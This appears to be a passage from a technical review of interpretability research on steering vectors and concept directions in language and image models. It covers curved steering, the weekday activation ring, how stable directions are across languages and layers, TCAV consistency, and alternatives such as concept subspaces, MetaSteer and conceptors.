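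The researchers also suggest checking whether the curved step is longer when an example is farther from its paired example of the opposite behaviour. For power-seeking, self-awareness and wealth-seeking, where curved steering won in Llama, the correlations were between 0.38 and 0.54. For corrigibility, where it lost, the correlation was −0.42. For the four traits, the correlations were between 0 and 0.14, and the check didn't separate the one win from the three losses. The pattern is promising for the multiple-choice behaviours, but it has to be tested on concepts that they didn't use to find it.

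### Points between the days

Drawing a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week means choosing all the points in between. Those points might represent something, such as Monday evening, or they might be as unnatural as the points on a straight line. *Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) examined this for the weekday ring, using the same kind of curve as Wurgaft and colleagues.

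They changed the activation for the weekday in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B instead of layer 28. As they moved the activation around the ring in equal steps, the output hardly changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. When they moved the activation at layer 28, the output changed smoothly. They found the same difference between layers with the arithmetic questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used.

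The smooth transitions in the earlier study may therefore be due more to the choice of layer than to the ring. Close to the output, the model has little processing left, so a gradual change in the activation almost automatically produces a gradual change in the probabilities. After a change in an early layer, many later layers can still pull an in-between activation towards one day or the other.

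The researchers also measured how much a very small change at layer 2 affects the activation at layer 28. Earlier studies had found that models respond less to small changes when the starting activation is one that a real input produces. Here, the response was weakest at the seven weekdays and stronger between them. For changes along the ring, it was 3.7 times as strong between the days as at them in Llama, 6.7 times in Mistral 7B and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. For changes in all directions together, these ratios were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01. The areas of weak response extended inwards and outwards from each day, like the spokes of a wheel.

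This pattern might arise only because the model has seven words for days and none for the points between them. When Gupta and colleagues removed those words from the possible outputs, the effect shrank but the seven steps remained. They also caution that weak sensitivity hasn't been proven to indicate that an activation is natural, so this part of the evidence is only suggestive.

Their search for inputs that land between the days is more direct. If positions on the ring represented time, a late hour on Monday should lie partway to Tuesday. Their prompts named 22 different hours on each day. The hour shifted the activation in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all of the variation between hours was at right angles to the plane of the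 ring.

The model didn't use these small shifts to represent the time of day either. With prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A step of the same length along the difference between late and early hours, with the part along the ring removed, made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the sign. So the model does have a direction for the time of day, but it is separate from the ring.

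For sentences that were uncertain between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations stayed near one of the two days' spokes, so they didn't fill the gaps either. They moved towards the centre as the sentence became less certain. In ordinary web text, activations for the same weekday were widely scattered, mostly because each passage shifted all seven days together. The researchers found this by replacing the weekday in each passage with the other six. When they subtracted the shared shift, the activations formed seven separate clusters.

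A smooth curve can therefore pass through points that don't represent any value in the model, even when it goes through the average activation for each real value. This weakens the argument that a curve is better because it stays among natural activations. It doesn't favor the straight line, which also passes through unnatural points and may miss the values in between.

Gupta and colleagues tested only weekdays, which come in seven separate values, so it is unclear how far the objection applies to other concepts. The curve for ages passes through an average for every year from 10 to 100, which leaves little room for invented points. The curves for FLUX.1 pass near only five named levels, and the published tests cover only those levels. A prompt for hair between "wavy" and "curly" would show whether the model's own activation falls on the part of the curve between them.

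## Whether one direction holds across inputs and layers

Most of the experiments described so far used a vector on inputs much like the ones that produced it. If a concept has one fixed direction, its vector should also work on other kinds of input, and vectors from different layers should at least do the same job. The evidence is strong for reading a concept from new inputs, but weaker for steering and for agreement between layers.

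### A thousand pairs of opposites

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a concept's direction stays the same. The researchers chose 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as warmth and coldness, and described each pair in a sentence or two. Two language models then wrote 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, in five languages and ten genres, or about two million in all. Each story has a counterpart that shows the opposite side with the same characters and situation. The researchers ran the stories through Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and computed a difference-of-means vector for each pair.

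To test whether the direction stays the same, they left out one language, genre or author model at a time, computed the vector from the remaining stories, and used it to classify the left-out stories. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random story from one side has a larger projection on the vector than a random story from the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives the range of medians across the three models. Its last column compares the vector with one computed only from the left-out stories.

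| Stories left out | AUROC on those stories | Cosine similarity of the two vectors |
|---|---|---|
| One language | 0.997–0.999 | 0.95–0.96 |
| One genre | 0.999–1.000 | 0.91–0.92 |
| One author model | 0.993–0.998 | 0.87 |

One direction detects the concept almost perfectly in every group. But the groups' own directions aren't identical, since cosines of 0.95 and 0.87 correspond to angles of 18 and 30 degrees. For example, Mandarin stories are shifted from those in the other four languages by 9 to 12 percent of the vector's length.

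Much of the high accuracy could come from wording, because a simple score based on English word counts separated the two sides with a median AUROC of 0.986. Transfer to a new language is better evidence, because word counts from German or Spanish stories would hardly help classify Mandarin ones. For ten pairs, the researchers replaced the 60 most distinctive words with fillers such as "thing" and "place". Eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.94 with the originals, but the similarity for "utilitarian push" was only 0.78.

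### How many stories a direction needs

With only eight stories per side, the vectors classified new stories with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the model. But two vectors for the same pair, each computed from a separate set of eight stories per side, had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47, an angle of more than 60 degrees.

Both results are what we would expect from averaging a few examples in a space with thousands of dimensions. Write each estimated vector as v + e, where v is the vector that unlimited stories would give and e is the error. Errors from separate samples are nearly at right angles to each other and to v, as random vectors in so many dimensions usually are. The cosine similarity of two estimates is then about

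$$\frac{1}{1+r}, \qquad r = \frac{\|e\|^2}{\|v\|^2},$$

and r shrinks in proportion to the number of stories. A cosine of 0.43 means that r is 1.33, so the error is longer than the vector itself. With 128 stories for each side, r is 16 times smaller and the cosine should be 0.92. Scherbakov and colleagues measured 0.91 to 0.93.

The error harms classification much less. When r is 1.33, the estimate is about 49 degrees away from v, which reduces the gap between the two sides to 66 percent. If stories scatter equally in every direction, the scatter along the estimate is the same as along v, and an AUROC of 0.99 falls only to 0.94. The measured scores were somewhat lower, probably because both the stories and the errors vary more in some directions than in others. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a vector points the right way, which matters for concept activation vectors that users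 compute from a few dozen pictures.

Sampling error can't explain the angles in the table, though. When the researchers kept each story with its counterpart, two vectors, each from 500 stories per side, had a cosine of 0.994 to 0.995. By the same formula, a vector from only 100 such stories per side would have a cosine of about 0.985 with a vector from the rest, so the vectors do differ between genres and author models.

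Vectors for the same concept can differ more than vectors for separate concepts. In Qwen, the vectors for warmth versus coldness and empathy versus indifference have a cosine similarity of 0.94, while a single concept's vectors from the two author models typically have a similarity of 0.87. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore warn that a large projection onto one concept's vector may come from a nearby concept.

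### Steering, ordinary text and long tasks

To test the vectors' effect, the researchers added them to the activations while the models answered 24 neutral prompts for each pair. Another language model gave each answer 0 to 2 points each for expressing the intended side, relevance and fluency, and the steering score was the harmonic mean of the three. An answer with 1, 2 and 1 points would score 1.2. At the best layer and strength, the average was 1.24 for Qwen, 1.27 for Llama and 1.18 for Gemma, so one vector per pair works moderately well across prompts. At the highest strength, 47 percent of Qwen's answers became very repetitive when steered towards the second side of a pair, compared with 2 percent of Gemma's.

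The study doesn't show that steering carries over between languages. The researchers tried 20 pairs in seven languages, but even their smallest step was two to three times the size of the largest in the main test. The text broke down, and the average score for expressing the concept never exceeded 0.3 out of 2.

They also searched for the concepts in 128,000 chat exchanges and as many web passages. For each side of each pair, they took the 128 texts with the highest scores and had a language model check the phrases that produced those scores. Every pair had at least one confirmed example in each model, and nearly all had 16 or more. But this test is much weaker than the one on stories. Only about half of the selected texts contained a confirmed phrase, and the search couldn't measure how many examples the vectors missed.

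All the story vectors come from pairs of opposites, with no intermediate amounts. Their success is evidence that the separation between opposites carries over to new inputs, but it doesn't show that the order of intermediate amounts does. The study's one graded test used product reviews with one, two, four and five stars. The groups were in the right order at all 37 layers of Qwen, but the direction used to order them came from the reviews themselves and had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the average story vector.

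The way researchers present a text to the model also changes the vector. Across five formats, such as a bare story or a story given as the assistant's reply, average cosine similarities between the vectors ranged from about 0.90 to 0.98. The vectors that changed most were for contrasts in how someone writes or reasons, such as verbosity versus terseness. Vectors for emotional or moral contrasts, such as comforting versus tormenting, hardly changed.

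Whether a direction keeps its meaning matters when researchers track it through a changing context. Scherbakov and colleagues tracked fixed directions while three models worked on coding tasks that were impossible by design. Projections towards "fear" rose over the course of the task in all three models. In Qwen, the projection for sycophancy rose on turns when the model ran tests and fell when it then wrote files. Interpreting these shifts as changes in the concept assumes that each direction keeps its meaning throughout the task. Running tests and writing files produce different kinds of text, so part of the rise and fall in Qwen may come from the format.

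### Comparing vectors from different layers

Layers in an image classifier often have different numbers of activations, so a single list of numbers can't serve for all of them. Nicolson and colleagues therefore ask whether two layers' vectors have the same effect. Write f for the computation that leads from the earlier layer to the later one. The vectors v₁ and v₂ are consistent if, for every activation a at the earlier layer,

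$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2 .$$

Suppose f sets negative numbers to zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 then raises the output by 1. Adding 1 to −0.5 raises the output by 0.5, and adding 1 to −3 leaves the output at zero, so no single v₂ fits all three cases.

Nicolson and colleagues prove that, for a smooth f, consistent vectors exist only if f is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats with every step of v₁. They consider this unlikely in a trained network. However, a function that doesn't change along v₁ also counts as repeating, so some simple nonlinear functions meet the condition. For example, f(a₁, a₂) = (a₁, a₂²) isn't linear, but adding (1, 0) to its input always adds (1, 0) to its output. The network would still have to process the concept separately from everything else, which is a strong requirement.

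They then measured the mismatch for small steps along the "striped" vector in ResNet-50. Even the best vector that gradient descent could find for the later layer left some error. The ordinary concept activation vector left more error, though less than random vectors did, so the two layers' vectors are related but not equivalent.

The mismatch can change an audit's conclusions. In a network trained on artificial images of coloured shapes, "cross" seemed to raise the logit for "solid red squares" at one layer and lower it at the next. The concept classifiers were more than 93 percent accurate at both layers. In ResNet-50, stripes seemed to count towards "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer but not in earlier ones.

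To find out how common this is, the researchers checked whether each layer's TCAV score was above or below its chance level. They scored agreement from 0, for an even split between layers, to 1, for all layers on the same side. The average was 0.84 for the artificial images and 0.87 for ResNet-50, so on average over 90 percent of layers were on the majority side. But at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest in 23 percent of the cases for the artificial images and 14 percent for ResNet-50, which is too often to rely on a single layer.

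### Red triangles and stripes on the left

Nicolson and colleagues also used the artificial images to study how a vector comes to represent more than its label. When colour and shape were independent in the training images, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. When triangles were the only red shapes, the similarity was small but positive. When every triangle was red and every red shape was a triangle, the two vectors were almost the same. Vectors for different colours had negative similarities, so the vector for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green".

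In the network trained on images where only triangles were red, "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", which isn't defined by colour. The researchers attribute this to the overlap between the vectors. They argue that the network probably didn't use red, because it recognised all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. But it could have used red as extra evidence without making a mistake, since every red shape was a triangle. Either way, the "red" vector clearly depends on an association in the training images, and it may mislead on images where that association doesn't hold.

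A concept's vector can also depend on where the concept appears. Suppose a layer has one number for stripes in the left half of a picture and another for stripes in the right half. If the example pictures all have stripes on the left, the resulting vector is (1, 0). A picture with stripes on the right has the activation (0, 1), so its projection on that vector is zero.

The researchers deliberately produced position-dependent vectors by restricting where the concept appeared in the example pictures. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the vectors for stripes on the left and triangles on the left had high TCAV scores, while the scores for the same concepts on the right often didn't differ from chance. They recommend this as a test of whether a network is sensitive to position. However, individual vectors from unrestricted pictures were also uneven across the image. The pattern changed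 with the random pictures used for comparison, and it evened out only when the researchers averaged many vectors.

Several of these problems appeared together in a skin-cancer classifier. With random pictures as the contrast, vectors for medical signs such as irregular blood vessels were only 50 to 65 percent accurate. Using pictures without the sign instead raised accuracy to 60 to 75 percent. But vectors with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular vessels, were now often the most similar. The researchers conclude that the vectors don't represent their labels. A simpler explanation is that both vectors partly represent the presence of vessels, because both came from a comparison with pictures that had none.

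The TCAV scores for many of these signs agreed across layers, so agreement between layers doesn't guarantee that a vector has the right meaning. For rulers in the photograph, two layers had almost equally accurate vectors, but one suggested that a ruler made "melanoma" more likely and the other suggested the opposite.

Scherbakov and colleagues avoid some of this ambiguity by naming both ends of every vector. They point out that comparing calm with the average of many other emotions, most of them unpleasant, mainly gives a direction from negative to positive feeling rather than from anxious to calm.

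### Behaviours that resist steering

An average steering score can hide failures on individual prompts. Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that reliability depends heavily on the behaviour and that some behaviours hardly respond at all, according to Joschka Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Vectors that work on average can push individual answers the wrong way, and they may stop working when the prompt changes.

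Braun looked for geometric measures that predict these failures, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality. In each question, only one answer matches the behaviour. Braun computed a difference-of-means vector from 250 questions and added it while the model answered 500 others. Braun measured the effect as the change in the matching answer's logit minus the change in the other answer's logit. Steering is unreliable if this effect is negative for many questions.

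Behaviours were easier to steer reliably when the directions from their individual questions were more similar. Each question's direction is the activation with the answer that matches the behaviour minus the activation with the answer that doesn't. The steering vector is the mean of these differences, and their similarity is measured as their average cosine similarity to that vector.

A small example suggests why. Suppose three questions have the differences (1, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, 0.5), and each answer depends on movement along that question's own difference. The mean is (0.33, 0.17). Its dot product is 0.33 with each of the first two differences and −0.25 with the third, so moving along the mean helps on the first two questions and hurts on the third.

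The other predictor is how far apart the two kinds of activation are when projected on the steering vector:

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}} .$$

Here m₊ and m₋ are the mean projections for matching and non-matching answers, and s₊² and s₋² are the corresponding variances of the projections. Behaviours with better separation were also easier to steer.

Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. Both measures fit that explanation, but they would also be low if the behaviour had one fixed direction but a weak signal. As with the vectors from eight stories, noise in thousands of dimensions can make individual difference vectors point in very different directions even when they share one underlying direction. Telling the two explanations apart would require averaging the vectors within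 groups of similar questions and checking whether the groups' average vectors still point in different directions.

Steering vectors computed from seven types of prompt pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one type tended to be hard to steer with the others, so failures depend more on the behaviour than on the type of prompt.

### Replacing the single vector

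Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, represent a concept with a distribution of vectors because single vectors are unstable. For each of 16 concepts, such as "bird" and "town", they had GPT-4o write 5,000 texts with the concept and 5,000 without it. They drew 1,000 of each at random, trained a logistic classifier on a language model's activations, and repeated this 1,000 times. The mean and variance of the classifiers' weights in each dimension define a normal distribution, which they call a Gaussian concept subspace. Any vector within one standard deviation of the mean can represent the concept. They report that such vectors made film reviews more joyful while keeping them fluent, and did so better than a difference of means or a single classifier's vector.

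This approach drops the single vector but largely keeps the idea of a single direction. All 1,000 vectors for a concept come from the same pool of texts, so they differ largely because of sampling error, and the differences should shrink with larger samples. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a concept has many facets and may occupy several dimensions. Testing that would require comparing vectors from different kinds of text, as Scherbakov and colleagues did with genres. Steering may have improved mostly because averaging the vectors reduces this error.

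Other methods make the change depend on the input, as steering along a curve does. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, train small adjustments to the weights of a model's attention heads. They use pairs of better and worse answers for many concepts. The adjustments stay fixed after training, but their effect depends on the text:

$$h(x, c) \approx h_0(x) + \alpha(x, c)\, d(x, c) .$$

Here h₀(x) is the ordinary activation for a prompt x, and the size α and direction d of the change depend on both the prompt and the concept c. Ordinary steering uses the same α and d for every prompt.

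On AxBench, a steering benchmark with a similar score out of 2, MetaSteer averaged between 1.51 and 1.62 in six models. Prompting, the best method previously reported there, scored between 0.97 and 1.53. On a benchmark for personality traits, MetaSteer was slightly better in three models and slightly worse in the other three. We can't tell from the AxBench gains how much depending on context helps, because MetaSteer also changes every layer and has far more adjustable numbers than a single vector.

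Jafari and colleagues tested whether MetaSteer's changes still follow a fixed direction by averaging them over prompts for each concept and comparing the result with the difference of means. The match varied between concepts. They caution that a poor match doesn't rule out some other fixed direction. A good match wouldn't show that the direction is constant either, because averaging removes the variation between prompts. A direct test would compare the changes for individual prompts with one another. By design, MetaSteer doesn't require its changes to follow a fixed direction, and it provides no concept vector on which to project an activation.

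Conceptors keep a fixed representation but allow several directions. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, compute them from both sides of a contrast, such as positive and negative reviews. If R is the covariance matrix of all these activations and I is the identity matrix, the conceptor is

$$C = R\,(R + \lambda I)^{-1} .$$

Multiplying by C shrinks an activation's distance from the mean by different amounts in different directions. Along a principal direction where the activations have variance r, it keeps a fraction r/(r + λ) of that distance.

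Suppose the two groups are equally large and their means are 2 apart along the first coordinate, which adds 1 to the variance there, but equal along the second. If the variance within each group is 0.25 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, and λ is 1, the conceptor keeps 56 percent along the first and 50 percent along the second. The researchers acknowledge that additional directions like the second may reflect topic or wording.

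Their test of whether a contrast carries over to new topics also tests whether the direction stays constant. They left out one group of texts, such as tweets about one political topic, and found 20 directions from the remaining groups. They then measured the share of the squared length of the left-out group's difference of means that lay in the span of those directions. Across five models, this share was 43 to 96 percent for sentiment, 30 to 92 percent for depression and 30 to 74 percent for political stance. At the final layer, the 20 directions captured 15 to 56 percentage points more than the single difference-of-means direction did.

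So a direction found on some topics can miss much of the same contrast on another. Part of the shortfall is probably sampling error, because the depression collection has only 196 sentences in 14 groups. That leaves seven sentences for each side of a group, about as few as in the unstable vectors computed from eight stories.

Text that the researchers steered with conceptors expressed the intended concept more often than text they steered with three methods based on means. A conceptor rescales whatever deviation from the mean an activation already has, so it treats the two sides of a contrast alike and leaves an activation at the mean unchanged. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues value this because one filter can strengthen either side. But it also means that conceptors give up more than the single direction, because a conceptor alone doesn't specify which way is more and which way is less.
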